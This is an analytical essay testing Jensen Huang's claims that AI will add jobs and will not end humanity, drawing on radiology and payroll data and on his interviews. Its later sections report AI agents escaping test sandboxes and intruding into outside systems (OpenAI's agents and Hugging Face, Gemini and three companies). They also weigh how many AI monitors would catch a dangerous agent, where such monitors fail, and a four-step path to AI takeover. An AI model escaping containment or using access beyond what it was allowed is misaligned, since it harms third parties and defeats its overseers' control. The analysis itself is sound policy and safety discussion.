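Imagine a profession of 1 million people in which 50,000 leave each year and employers hire 50,000 graduates to replace them. Each graduate spends three years in a junior post before moving up. Then AI takes over enough junior work that employers hire only 25,000 graduates a year. After three years, half of the junior posts are gone, as Amodei forecast for office work in general. Nobody has been sacked, and the profession has shrunk by only 75,000 jobs, or 7.5%. If nursing and construction have added 75,000 jobs over the same period, total employment hasn't changed.

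Junior staff are exposed because of the kind of work they do. Aneesh Raman, an executive at LinkedIn, gave the example of first-year lawyers who learned their trade by reviewing documents. AI can do much of that reviewing, while a partner who wins clients and takes responsibility for the advice may become more productive. The firm could then earn more and hire fewer graduates. Eventually it would run short of partners too, since partners start out as juniors, but the shortage would come years after the savings and may well affect a competitor.

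In that outcome Amodei would be right about entry-level office work but wrong about unemployment of 10% to 20%.

### Replies to the case

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and one of Korinek's co-authors on the scenarios, doubts that a jobs crisis is close. In July 2026 he wrote that he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*). His main reason is that AI's abilities are "stubbornly jagged". The US Labor Department lists the tasks in each occupation, and there is no occupation in which people use Claude for all of them. Complex work still needs someone to direct the AI and catch its mistakes.

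These bottlenecks can help workers, because when AI makes most of a project cheap, customers spend a larger share of their money on the steps that still need a person. But employers can cut jobs long before AI does "all the tasks" in them. Bottlenecks also protect workers only while they last, and anyone who expects AI to learn every task doubts that they will. McCrory himself acknowledges that things could look very different if AI starts to automate innovation.

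Slow adoption is another reason to expect a gentler change. In the substantial scenario, AI can do about half of all knowledge work by 2030, but people still do most of that work without it. Adoption is one of the main points dividing the camps that Tawil describes in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour within roughly a decade, and the "patient" expect it to displace some workers and help others more gradually. In slides published by the Bank of England, Korinek lists several obstacles and labels them all temporary: delays in rolling out the technology, know-how that nobody has written down, customers' trust in people, and the law. Judging by the arithmetic of job searches, the delay could help workers a lot, but it wouldn't determine the eventual level of employment.

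The most durable reply to the argument from full substitution is that people sometimes want a human being, and a machine can't take over a task when the customer is paying for the person. Altman's experience with his own messages is a small example. The same preference could sustain teaching, nursing, therapy and live performance even if machines became technically better at them, but it is unclear how many jobs it would support. Huang expects call centres to become highly automated even though their business is talking to people, which suggests the preference is weak when a customer just wants a refund.

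Much of the remaining work would be manual, and the scenarios probably understate the risk to those jobs. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why their scenarios stop at 2030. If useful robots arrive when Huang predicts, electricians and builders could also be at risk of losing their jobs soon after 2030.

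## What the employment figures show

To back his case in Fort Worth, Huang said the number of radiologists worldwide had grown by about 20%, paralegals by about 10% and manufacturing jobs by about 50%, according to the Chinese transcript in 林's *黄仁勋：未来的世界必然是开源与闭源模型并存* (2026). At Computex in June, he had said the number of software engineers was also rising. He gave no source for the percentages and specified a period, the past few years, only for manufacturing.

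Occupations grow and shrink for many reasons, so even an accurate percentage wouldn't show that AI caused the growth. Researchers get better evidence by comparing jobs AI can do with jobs it can't. But Huang's figures are worth checking first, because he cites them as proof that the forecasters are wrong.

### Radiologists

American hospitals never followed Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, and his five-year deadline passed in 2021. The number of radiology residency positions, in which qualified doctors train as specialists, rose by about 33% to 1,449 between 2010 and 2025, according to *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* in Radiology Business.

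The number of practising radiologists grew more slowly, rising about 12% from 2010 to 2022, to 38,306, according to a Yale School of Medicine study reported in the same article. Because the American population was also growing, the number of radiologists per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* quotes the study's lead, Ajay Malhotra, as saying of the larger training pipeline that "almost none of that growth has reached patients". The study took its training figures from the national residency matching programme and its headcount from a health resources database, according to Practical Reviews.

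Older counts by the American Medical Association, which appear in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Chart 2. Total number of radiologists mainly providing patient care, 2000–19*, allow a comparison of the years before and after Hinton spoke. The association counted 34,230 radiologists in 2010, almost exactly the number that the Yale study's 12% growth implies, so it is probably safe to join the two series:

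| Period | Radiologists at the start | Radiologists at the end | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2000–2010 | 28,444 | 34,230 | 1.9% |
| 2010–2016 | 34,230 | 36,493 | 1.1% |
| 2016–2022 | 36,493 | 38,306 | 0.8% |

The number of radiologists grew fastest in the decade before modern AI reached the profession, which fits poorly with Huang's claim that AI drove the growth. But he dates superhuman computer vision to 2019 or 2020, and these counts stop in 2022, too soon afterwards to refute his claim or to show that AI added radiologists.

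Huang's 20% is also a little high for the United States. Imaging Technology News reported the closest figure, a 17.3% rise in data running to 2023, from the Neiman Health Policy Institute, a radiology research group. A government survey in May 2023 put the number of radiologists at only 31,960. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives that estimate a standard error of 5.2%, so the true number could easily be 10% higher or lower, a margin that could hide several years of growth. These figures are all American, while Huang was talking about the whole world.

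#### Why the profession kept growing

Hinton's forecast failed partly for the reason Huang gives, that reading scans is only one of a radiologist's tasks. Doctors were also ordering more scans. In *An Ongoing Partnership*, the American College of Radiology described rising scan volumes and a mismatch between supply and demand that was putting its members under enormous stress.

Entry to radiology is also tightly restricted, which limits what the example can prove. A radiologist needs a medical degree, a licence and years of specialist training. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, funds many training places, up to a legal cap. Radiology Business' *Attrition is not a primary driver of the current national radiologist workforce* reported that the American College of Radiology has supported a bill to lift that cap.

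During a labor shortage, headcount is a poor measure of demand. Suppose hospitals want 45,000 radiologists but only 38,000 exist. If AI lets each of them read 18% more scans, hospitals need only about 38,000. Demand for radiologists has fallen by about 7,000, yet nobody has lost a job and the official count hasn't changed. The count would fall only if AI raised each radiologist's output further and hospitals didn't find more patients to scan.

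Forecasts of the number of radiologists also depend heavily on training places. The Neiman institute expects the supply of radiologists to grow by nearly 26% over 30 years if the number of residents stays the same, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist shortage will persist into 2055 without counteraction*. With more training places, supply could grow by about 40%. The institute expects the use of scans to rise by 17% to 27%.

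Headcount is also slow to reflect a cut in training, because training takes years. There were 5,630 radiology residents in 2024, roughly four times the number of positions offered each year, so a hospital that stopped taking trainees in 2016 would have noticed few missing specialists before 2020. The residency figures are therefore better evidence against Hinton than the headcount, because they show that hospitals still expected to need radiologists nine years after he said to stop training them.

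Radiology shows that a job need not disappear within a few years of a machine getting good at its best-known task. The same is probably true of other licensed professions with long waiting lists. It applies much less well to marketing assistants or customer service staff, because no law limits how many of them there can be, and few employers have enough customers waiting to absorb a sudden jump in output.

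### Paralegals, software engineers and factory jobs

Huang's paralegal figure is hard to assess without a starting year, because a 10% rise would be quick over three years but slow over ten. A total also doesn't show who is getting the work, since a law firm can hire experienced paralegals while cutting junior posts.

Huang's claim about software engineers fits poorly with his own evidence. In the GitHub data he cited, code commits tripled between 2023 and 2026 while the number of developers "stayed roughly flat", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA’s CEO Says the Jobs Doomsayers Have It Backwards. Here’s Why* (2026). If commits were a fair measure of output, that would put the elasticity of demand close to 1, where employment neither grows nor shrinks.

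Employment of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, while the number of older developers has grown, according to Stanford figures in the Miami Herald's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang has 2 words for your AI job fears*. Huang could therefore be right about overall employment and still be giving poor advice to a student choosing a degree.

Huang's figure of a 50% rise in manufacturing jobs depends on what he meant by manufacturing. In the transcript, he says these jobs multiplied because AI data centres need so much computing equipment. TechCentral.ie also linked the figure to data-centre construction. In his June interview with the Associated Press, he put the number of American jobs from AI at about 600,000, and he counted electricians and building workers as manufacturing, according to 艾. So he was probably describing the people who build and equip data centres, though he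 didn't say in which country.

Huang's figure of 600,000 jobs is wrong as a claim about American manufacturing in general. Axios pointed out that total manufacturing employment is still below its post-pandemic peak. The figure doesn't fit the building trades either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) reports that the United States had 6.4 million construction and extraction workers in May 2025. If all 600,000 jobs were new and in those occupations, they would have raised the total by roughly a tenth.

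A 50% rise is believable for specialists in data centres, because there were few of them to begin with. Huang's promise of "hundreds of thousands" of new jobs, repeated in Fore's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will create ‘hundreds of thousands’* (2026), is a much safer claim than the percentage.

### Young workers in AI-exposed occupations

An occupation is AI-exposed if current AI systems can perform or speed up a large share of its tasks. Several research teams have combined measures of exposure with employment records to see whether exposed occupations are doing worse, according to Brookings, an American think tank.

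The best-known study of this kind is Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), from Stanford University. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. The three economists sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared what happened in each group after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

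They found no sign of widespread job loss. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed jobs. Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so employment in the exposed ones fell by less than 19%. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by 1.9%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

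The gap is getting wider. It was 15% on the same measure in data to July 2025. It opened as Axios described, with employers hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations were less likely to leave or lose their jobs than before.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then used Anthropic's data on requests to Claude to distinguish occupations where people mostly hand tasks to AI, which the researchers call automation, from those where people mostly work on tasks with it. Employment of young workers fell where automation was common, but employment was flat or rising where people used AI as a collaborator, particularly for experienced staff.

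This result doesn't fully support either side. The gains among experienced workers resemble Huang's account of AI making people more valuable, but the losses are among the people Amodei was worried about.

A possible reason is that the groups have different kinds of knowledge. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's summary of the paper, distinguishes knowledge learned from textbooks and written procedures from knowledge gained through practice. New graduates mostly have the first kind, which AI is good at reproducing.

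### Other explanations for weak youth hiring

The Stanford team calls its results descriptive and does not claim that AI caused the gap. Critics offered other explanations when the first version appeared in August 2025. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). American rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT was released. When borrowing is expensive, companies put off expanding and hire fewer beginners. Technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic and were correcting for it.

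To test such explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations that were similar in other respects. For this test they used firms that ADP had followed since 2018. Here is how far employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind growth in the least exposed fifth:

| What the comparison holds constant | Gap (percentage points) | Standard error |
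| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates now look like a weak explanation for the gap, because they make almost no difference to it and it kept growing long after they had peaked. Over-hiring in technology doesn't explain the gap either, since it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations. By November 2022, young workers in exposed jobs had also returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to their peers, so the later decline is more than the end of a pandemic boom.

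Education is a much bigger problem. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap by half. With all three controls, the remaining gap is less than twice its standard error, so it could be chance. Employers may have lost interest in new graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is best at the work graduates do, so holding education constant may also remove part of AI's own effect. The data can't separate the two explanations.

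A general hiring slump could also explain the gap. Since 2022 American employers have hired and dismissed fewer people, which is hardest on anyone looking for a first job. Occupations exposed to AI more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later and would face the slump at the ages the study examines. But the study found a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree, and among 18- to 21-year-olds.

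Another weakness in the data is that employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. ADP's sample over-represents large firms and exposed occupations, and includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout.

The headline figure of 19% also can't be compared directly with the 13% and then 16% gaps reported in earlier versions of the paper, because those were adjusted for shocks that hit a whole firm at once and the 19% is not. Without that adjustment, the estimate rose from 15% to 19% in eleven months. Estimates that include it still point in the same direction, but after improvements to the data they depend more on the details of the method.

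AI probably explains part of the gap, because the decline is concentrated among young people and in jobs where AI replaces tasks, and none of the other explanations predicts both. The size of AI's contribution is unknown.

### Britain and customer service

Other researchers have since found similar effects on the hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. The effects began in 2022, which is early for AI to be the only cause, because ChatGPT did not come out until that November.

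Comparing occupations within one country controls for anything that depresses all youth hiring equally, such as a weak economy, but not for a shock that hits office work harder than other work. The British result is therefore open to some of the same objections as the Stanford one, although it makes a purely American cause less likely.

Customer service is a fairer test than radiology of what happens when AI can do most of a job, because Huang expects heavy automation in call centres. SIEPR reported that, in the ADP data, employment of young customer service representatives has fallen since ChatGPT's release, while employment of older ones has held roughly steady or grown. Other exposed jobs have also seen losses mainly among beginners so far, and employers still want experienced staff.

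### Counting layoffs

Employers planning American job cuts in May 2026 cited AI more often than any other reason, attributing 38,579 cuts to it, the Miami Herald reported. It was the first time AI had been the top reason. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks these announcements every month.

The count is based on the job cuts employers announce and the reasons they give. It doesn't show whether the cuts happen, whether software takes over the work, or whether the same company is hiring in another department. Even taken at face value, 38,579 cuts amount to about one job for every 4,300 people in the American workforce.

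Employers have an incentive to blame layoffs on AI, because investors would rather hear about automation than about falling sales or overhiring. Some companies also cut staff to free up money for AI, and Axios reported that analysts see this behind many of the layoff announcements. A firm that cuts 1,000 jobs to pay for a data centre can truthfully blame AI, even though no AI system does the work those people did.

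The count can also be too low, because a company that stops recruiting graduates has no layoffs to announce. The Stanford researchers found the effect in reduced hiring, though they mention a study of California by Hyman and colleagues with suggestive evidence that graduates in exposed jobs are being laid off more often.

Private trackers can be even less precise. IBTimes UK cited one, Layoffhedge, that counted 107,775 of 172,130 job losses at 47 technology companies in the first part of 2026 as caused by AI. The article describes these as Americans losing their jobs, but its examples include Oracle's plan to cut 30,000 jobs worldwide.

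Goldman Sachs's estimate is more useful because it accounts for jobs gained as well as lost. Earlier in 2026 the bank estimated that AI was helping to remove a net 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects most, such as marketing, graphic design and customer service, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. The bank's previous estimate was about 16,000.

If AI removed 11,000 jobs a month, it would remove 1.3 million in ten years. Joseph Briggs forecasts 15 million displaced workers over the same period, or an average of 125,000 a month. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Briggs counts people who soon find other work. Still, the effect would have to become far larger than it was in early 2026 for his forecast to come true, and even larger for Amodei's.

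### Results that would count against each side

In September 2026, Huang told the All-In audience that events had already disproved Amodei's prediction about half of junior jobs, according to 艾. Amodei had made the forecast only 16 months earlier. The one-year version has clearly failed, but the five-year version runs until May 2030.

On current trends, the forecast will also fail. The Stanford gap widened by four percentage points in eleven months. At that rate, it will reach about 36% by May 2030. Fifteen of those points already existed within two months of the forecast. To reach 50% by then, the gap would have to grow nearly twice as fast. Age is also only a rough stand-in for seniority, since some people start office careers at 30.

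If unemployment is below 10% in May 2030 and the number of junior office jobs has fallen by a quarter or less, Amodei's original numbers will have been wrong. He said only that this "could" happen, so it is hard for any single outcome to prove him wrong, but his warning would be much less convincing if events never came close to it. A rise in unemployment would not by itself prove him right, because an ordinary recession could cause one. The job losses would have to be concentrated in occupations exposed to AI and continue while the economy grew.

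None of these figures contradict Huang's July denial that AI would eliminate half of all American jobs. His stronger claim, that AI is increasing the number of jobs, is easier to test. If AI lowers the price of work and demand rises so much that employers need more people, employment in exposed occupations should grow at least as fast as in the rest. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment grew by 4% in the most exposed fifth and by 6% in the whole sample. This is only mild evidence against his claim, because employment in the most exposed fifth still grew and might have grown slowly without AI.

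Huang set no deadline, but he says the backlog of unmet demand already exists, so employers have no reason to wait. The end of 2028 is a fair date to check. If total employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen by then while their output has risen, and experienced workers are faring worse along with beginners, his mechanism isn't working. If employment in those occupations has grown faster than in others and they are hiring graduates again, Amodei's case will look weak well before 2030.

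An earlier sign may come from workers in their late twenties. People whom employers didn't hire at 23 will soon be 27, and the gap should move up the age range with them unless they find another way into these jobs. In the Stanford comparison without controls, 26- to 30-year-olds in the most exposed jobs trailed by 4.8 percentage points, a gap too small to distinguish from chance given its standard error of 3.3. Brynjolfsson and colleagues plan to update their main figures every month.

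## Huang's argument that AI will not end humanity

Huang's claims about jobs can be checked against payroll records, but no comparable data exist for extinction, so his denial that AI will end humanity depends on his reasoning. In July he gave hardly any, beyond dismissing the fears as "science fiction". He explained his reasoning better in longer interviews with the podcasters Joe Rogan (December 2025) and Dwarkesh Patel (April 2026), and with CBS and the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein (both September 2026).

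The Klein interview, which the Times published on 23 September, has the most detail on safety. According to Dina's *'Don't ship the product'* (2026), much of it concerned an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models. Nvidia now owns Hugging Face (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down*, 2026).

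### Forecasts without science

Huang told Klein that existential fears are a "distraction" and "not grounded on science". *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning the United Nations about AI's risks to humanity at the time. Huang had made the same complaint to CBS about predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings* (CBS News, 2026). Earlier, on the podcast No Priors, he said that many people grew up enjoying science fiction but that it did not help them judge the danger, TechRadar reported.

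Huang has a point about the numbers. Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI will destroy society at 10%, but nobody can test that figure the way a weather forecaster can test a 10% chance of rain, by checking whether it rained on about a tenth of hundreds of such days. Hinton's figure is a judgement, and equally well-informed people arrive at very different ones.

But a missing measurement leaves the risk unknown, so it doesn't justify calling the risk small. In September, Dina distinguished "not grounded in science", a claim about evidence, from 0%, a claim about probability.

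Huang used to leave more room for doubt. *AI Isn't Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia's CEO Tells Rogan* (Ticong, 2025) quotes him telling Rogan that an AI takeover was "extremely unlikely". Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Joe Rogan* (2025) took its headline from another remark, that nobody "really knows" AI's endgame. This remark was probably less of a concession than it sounds. In TechSpot's account, Huang was asked about the race with China and answered that nobody really knows how AI will affect people's lives or geopolitics.

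### Hinton's record

When Klein raised the 10% estimate, Huang replied, "I would tell Geoff that it's irresponsible to say all that." He cited Hinton's failed forecast about radiologists. He also said that he loves Hinton but hates his predictions, according to *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决* (董静, 2026), a Chinese financial news site's account of the interview.

One bad forecast is a reason to trust Hinton less, particularly on timing, but it has no bearing on the credibility of the many other people who take the risk seriously. Sam Altman and Bill Gates, neither of whom told hospitals to stop training radiologists, both signed a 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside nuclear war as a danger.

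The radiology example supports a better argument than the one Huang drew from it. By Huang's account, Hinton was right about the technology but wrong about what hospitals would do with it. A forecast that goes straight from "AI will be smarter than us" to "AI will kill us" may also skip steps. Roughly, an AI system would have to pursue something harmful, escape the computers its developers keep it on, gain the means to do enormous damage, and then defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

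If each of those four steps had a 30% chance of happening once the one before it had happened, the chance of all four would be 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. At 56% each, it would be about 10%, which is Hinton's figure. Listing the steps can therefore lower the estimate a lot, but it doesn't have to. The radiology mistake is a good reason to ask Hinton about each step, but not to assume that his answers will be reassuring.

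### Safer as it gets stronger

Huang's main argument to Rogan was that AI improves gradually and that developers use much of the extra computing power to make it more accurate. A model that spends longer checking its answers makes fewer things up. According to SemiWiki's summary of the conversation, he also predicted gradual progress towards safety and accuracy. If each generation of AI is only somewhat stronger than the last, developers can fix its faults before building the next, and defenders always face a threat close to one they have already handled.

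On No Priors, Huang said that pessimistic messages were "scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer", according to Slashdot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026). That is hard to believe because, as 董静 reported, he also told Klein that $500 billion of venture capital had gone into companies built around AI in the previous six months.

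The more serious objection is that a more accurate model is not necessarily safer, because it gets better at whatever it is doing, including breaking into computers. In his interview with Huang, Patel raised the example of Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had just declined to release publicly. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system designed with security in mind.

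Huang was pleased. Finding bugs is "what AI is supposed to do", he told Patel, and programmers can fix a bug once they know about it. That is true, and it is the best evidence for his view that defences can advance along with AI. But defences kept up in this case because Anthropic chose to hold the model back while other companies repaired their software. Patel worried that a less careful developer might build such a model first and run a million copies of it.

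Huang answered that China already had enough computing power to train such a model, because Mythos had needed only a "fairly mundane" amount. He offered this as an argument against restricting chip sales, but it weakens the argument about defences, because a developer's head start may be short if the computing power is easy to get. Huang wanted American and Chinese researchers to agree on what not to use AI for. When Patel asked how building Chinese models on American technology would prevent attacks, he replied, "There's no guarantee either way."

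Patel also compared AI chips to enriched uranium, which countries refuse to sell freely even though it has peaceful uses. Huang called that "a lousy analogy" and said that the same logic would apply to electricity. People learned to use electricity safely through many fires and electrocutions, none of which endangered everybody. Learning from accidents works much less well for a technology whose worst accident would kill everyone, and Huang and Hinton disagree about whether AI is such a technology.

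### Thousands of agents watching one

Huang also told Patel that he expects a powerful AI agent to be "surrounded by thousands of AI agents" that keep it safe and secure. He said start-ups were already working on this, and called the idea of an agent running around with nobody watching it "kind of insane".

Adding more watching agents would greatly reduce the number of dangerous actions missed if their misses were independent. If each agent missed one dangerous action in ten, two would both miss one in a hundred, three would all miss one in a thousand, and a few dozen would miss practically none.

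The weak point is the assumption that the watchers fail independently. If they run on similar models with similar training, they'll tend to miss the same things. If one dangerous action in a hundred is of a kind that none of them recognises, the failure rate can't fall below 1%, however many watchers there are.

Having many watchers also causes more false alarms. If each of 1,000 watchers wrongly objects to one harmless action in a thousand, again independently, 63% of the agent's harmless actions will draw at least one objection. The agent's owner would have to ignore single objections, and might then ignore the only watcher that spots a real danger.

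Huang has a partial answer to the problem of shared blind spots. He said that the watchers need open models, so that many researchers can build systems "as formidable" as the ones they guard against. More builders would probably make the watchers more varied, with fewer shared blind spots. But open-weight models also let anyone run a capable agent with no watchers. Huang was also describing a future that he was sure would arrive, but it had not arrived when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face.

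### Containment and alignment

An AI system had already escaped by the time Huang spoke to Klein. Dina reported that Huang said the escape revealed two engineering problems, containment and alignment. Containment means keeping an AI system under test inside an isolated computing environment, or sandbox. Huang uses alignment to mean forbidding software to use certain methods of reaching its objective.

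Separating containment from alignment is useful because either can fail without the other. During a cybersecurity test, Google's Gemini model unexpectedly gained internet access and got into the systems of three real companies, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. Containment failed, but Google said that it didn't consider this a case of misalignment and that Gemini stopped each intrusion when it recognised that the systems were real.

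The division rests on Huang's view of what AI is. According to 董静's paraphrase, he told Klein that AI is software with an objective and no will of its own. That would rule out the film scenario in which a machine wakes up and decides it hates people, but the risk would remain, because a system can do harm in pursuit of an objective without wanting anything. Huang's own description of alignment implies this, since nobody would need to put some routes to an objective off limits unless software might otherwise take them.

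Huang also describes alignment more narrowly than people who work on it, who generally mean making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, by means they would accept. Huang's version deals with the means and assumes the objective is right. It also implies a list of prohibitions, and nobody can write a complete list for a system that finds routes its developers never thought of. For example, an agent told not to guess passwords might find one that an employee had left in a document.

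It is reasonable to call both engineering problems, but engineers take decades to solve some problems and never solve others. OpenAI acknowledged in September that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed indefinitely, Free Press Journal reported. Huang would presumably reply that the labs should then put more engineers on it. He told CBS this, and he told Klein the same thing with numbers.

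### The 80/20 comparison

According to Dina, Huang told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, while most AI labs put 80% into capability. He expects the labs' balance to flip and said the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold. 董静 reported that he said the balance needs to flip, which is a recommendation as well as a forecast.

Verification means checking that a chip does what its specification requires. Engineers do most of it in simulation, before a factory makes the chip, because they can't rewire a finished chip and a mistake in the design goes into every copy. It therefore makes sense for a chip company to spend far more on looking for faults than on designing the circuit.

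For AI labs, the effect of a flip would depend on whether they paid for the extra checking with new money or took it out of capability work. Here is what each would involve for a lab that now spends 100 units, assuming for simplicity that effort and computing power divide in the same way:

| | Capability | Evaluation | Evaluation's share | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 80 | 20 | 20% | 100 |
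| Flip within the same budget | 20 | 80 | 80% | 100 |
| Evaluation grows tenfold | 80 | 200 | 71% | 280 |
| Full flip, capability work unchanged | 80 | 320 | 80% | 400 |

Within a fixed budget, the labs would cut capability work by three-quarters, a drastic slowdown that is hard to reconcile with going "as fast as we can". Huang's tenfold growth in evaluation is much closer to the third row, in which the labs cut nothing and buy nearly three times as much computing power. The fourth row requires four times as much. However the labs did it, a large increase in testing would be a gain for safety, and Huang deserves credit for putting a number on it, which many calls for more safety work don't do.

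The comparison with chips is weaker than it looks, because chip engineers have a specification to check against. When a chip multiplies two numbers, only one answer is right. No equivalent specification covers how an AI agent should behave in every situation it might meet, so a lab could spend 80% of its effort on evaluation and still not know what to test for.

Chips and AI agents also differ in when the danger starts. A chip that exists only in simulation can't hurt anyone, so all the risk comes after shipping. But testers have to run an AI agent to find out what it does, and OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test. Huang's advice to labs with an unready product was "don't ship the product", but that can't prevent accidents during testing. More testing could even cause more accidents if containment is poor, so labs would have to fix containment first.

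### Liability and Klein's objection

Huang thinks the law already gives companies a strong reason to be careful. If a lab released something dangerous, he told Klein, "it could be civil liabilities, it could be criminal liabilities". He denied that he was against regulation, saying that "we have lots of laws and regulations" and should apply them.

This works well for ordinary harm, because a company that expects to pay for the damage its product does will spend money to prevent it. The incentive weakens once the possible damage exceeds the company's value. Suppose a lab worth $500 billion is considering a release with a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $100 trillion of damage, roughly the world's annual economic output. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is $500 million. A release that earned them $1 billion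 would therefore look like good business. Executives might fear prison more than bankruptcy, but only if they expect courts to still exist afterwards, and extinction would leave nobody to sue or prosecute.

Klein objected by citing a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI labs said that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. Two labs might both prefer to slow down together, but if only one does, it may lose customers and some of its staff to the other, and the less cautious company then has the most capable model. Both labs continue because they expect this.

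Huang said he couldn't "buy into the idea" that Americans were pushing these companies to launch untested products. "These are companies with agency," he said. He added that this was the first time he had heard a company say it needed exemptions from antitrust and product liability law before it could pace itself.

The first part of his answer doesn't address the objection, because the letter's complaint is about rival companies, not the public. He is right that any lab can decline to release a model it thinks unsafe, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But Nvidia is a poor guide to the risk of holding back. Huang told Patel that Nvidia's market share was growing, so it can delay a chip with less risk than a lab faces in falling behind its closest rival.

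The second part conflates product liability law with antitrust law. An exemption from product liability wouldn't help a company slow down, and anyone who asked for one in the name of safety would deserve Huang's suspicion. But antitrust law can prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back. TechSpot reported that four developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, already face a lawsuit alleging that their agreement to slow down breaches antitrust law. The plaintiffs call the plan self-serving, and they may be right, but the suit shows that such an agreement carries legal risk.

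Huang shares the plaintiffs' suspicion. According to Hong, he told CBS that the labs are "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have", which makes his charge of ulterior motives somewhat more specific. Others have made a similar charge against Huang. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called him an "unreliable narrator" who was promoting his own agenda and business. Neither accusation is much help in judging whether AI is dangerous, because people with a commercial interest in a claim are sometimes right about it.

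### Whether the statements fit together

Within ten days in September 2026, Huang said four things that are not obviously compatible:

| Occasion | What he said | Condition he attached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All-In Summit, 14 September | AI companies should pause or pace their work | If they feel that the company is "out of control" |
| CBS excerpt, 18 September | "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else" | Never ship a product that is unsafe or not ready |
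| CBS excerpt, 18 September | There is a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030 | None |
| Klein interview, 23 September | "We have to shut the labs down" | If they say there is no way to contain their experiments |

They are consistent if Huang was stating a rule and a prediction. The rule is that a company should go as fast as it safely can, stop if it loses control, and close if it can never regain it. He said nearly this in the full CBS interview, "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should." The prediction is that no lab will get into so much trouble that the world ends before 2030. On this reading, his line about shutting the labs was mostly a challenge to executives to stop describing their products as uncontrollable unless they were prepared to close their labs.

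Huang's prediction that AI will not end humanity could also be correct even if containment failed. He told Klein that if experiments were bound to escape and "damage the world", the harm to humanity would be too great. Damage on that scale could still fall well short of killing everyone.

OpenAI has said that the industry can't safely continue at full speed indefinitely with its current methods. If that is true, at least some labs should slow down under Huang's own rule, perhaps soon, and "irrespective of anybody else" is bad advice for them. Dina noted that his remark about pausing is close to what the pacing proposals ask for. His disagreement with Amodei would then be much smaller than "complete nonsense" suggests.

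Huang's rule relies on a company to notice and admit that it is out of control. He could say that he doesn't believe the labs' warnings, but if lab executives exaggerate danger for commercial reasons, as he suspects, they might hide it for the same reasons. That would make them the wrong people to decide when to stop.

Huang's claim that there is zero probability of AI killing everyone by 2030 is less well supported than his other claims. Taking precautions against AI accidents implies that accidents are possible, though not that one could end humanity. The probability is exactly zero only if uncontained AI would be incapable of killing everyone by then, or if somebody would shut it down in time in every case. Monitoring AI agents, improving sandboxes and testing more would all make a catastrophe less likely, but none of them would rule it out. These arguments support, at most, the phrase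 Huang used with Rogan, "extremely unlikely".

Huang told Klein that he supports third-party safety auditors, as do the employees in their letter. Auditors would help with the question of who decides, because they could tell a lab that it had lost control before its own executives were willing to say so. But if the lab carried on anyway, they could do little unless a law or contract required it to stop.

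## The case that AI could end humanity, and a view in between

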